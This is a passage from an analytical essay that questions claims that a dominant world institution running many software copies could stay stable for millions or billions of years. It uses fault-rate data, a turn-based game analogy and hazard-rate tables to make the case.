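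Rare faults also take a very long time to find. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from one command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. If an arrangement ran 5,000 copies of its software, each such fault would cause an error about once a year on average, and could then be corrected in every copy.

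This works only if the failure disables one copy and leaves the others able to respond. If a fault lets an opponent take control of every site at once, its first occurrence ends the arrangement, because nobody is left to repair it. Until then, the fault's hazard rate doesn't fall, however long the arrangement runs without trouble.

Eubanks illustrates the difficulty with a game. A player may act or wait on each turn, and acting at the wrong time is fatal. One player notices that acting seems safe on odd-numbered turns and does so 499 times. But acting is fatal on odd multiples of 999, so the player dies on turn 999. A single player has to predict this exception without having seen it, whereas a large population with varied habits would survive because some members would happen to wait on that turn.

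A dominant world institution would be a single player in this sense, even if it kept thousands of copies of its software. It could gain some of the population's advantage by testing different policies in simulations or small regions, and by studying near misses. These methods would help with dangers that also appear on a small scale, but some dangers, such as a successful worldwide coup, might occur without any smaller event beforehand to serve as a warning.

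### A million years or forever

Forethought's paper claims stability for millions and perhaps trillions of years, not forever. Over any fixed period, the cumulative hazard only has to stay low until the end, so the failure rate doesn't have to fall. The table shows what a 99% chance of survival requires.

| Goal | Highest constant hazard rate | Highest constant chance of failure in each of MacAskill's periods |
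|---|---|---|
| a million years | one in 100 million per year | 0.06% |
| a billion years | one in 100 billion per year | 0.04% |
| forever | none above zero | none above zero |

If the hazard rate is constant, surviving a billion years is a thousand times as demanding as surviving a million. If surviving each period equips an arrangement to survive one twice as long, a billion years is less than twice as demanding as a million, because it takes only ten more periods. The case for extremely long survival therefore depends heavily on whether an arrangement can keep making itself safer as it ages.

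An objection to endless survival may hardly affect a claim about a million years. An unavoidable shared hazard of one in a billion per year rules out lasting forever but leaves a 99.9% chance of lasting a million years. The founders would also need only five copies of their data for that period on the schedule above. They would still have to justify a hazard rate three million times lower than the limit that a century without failure can establish.
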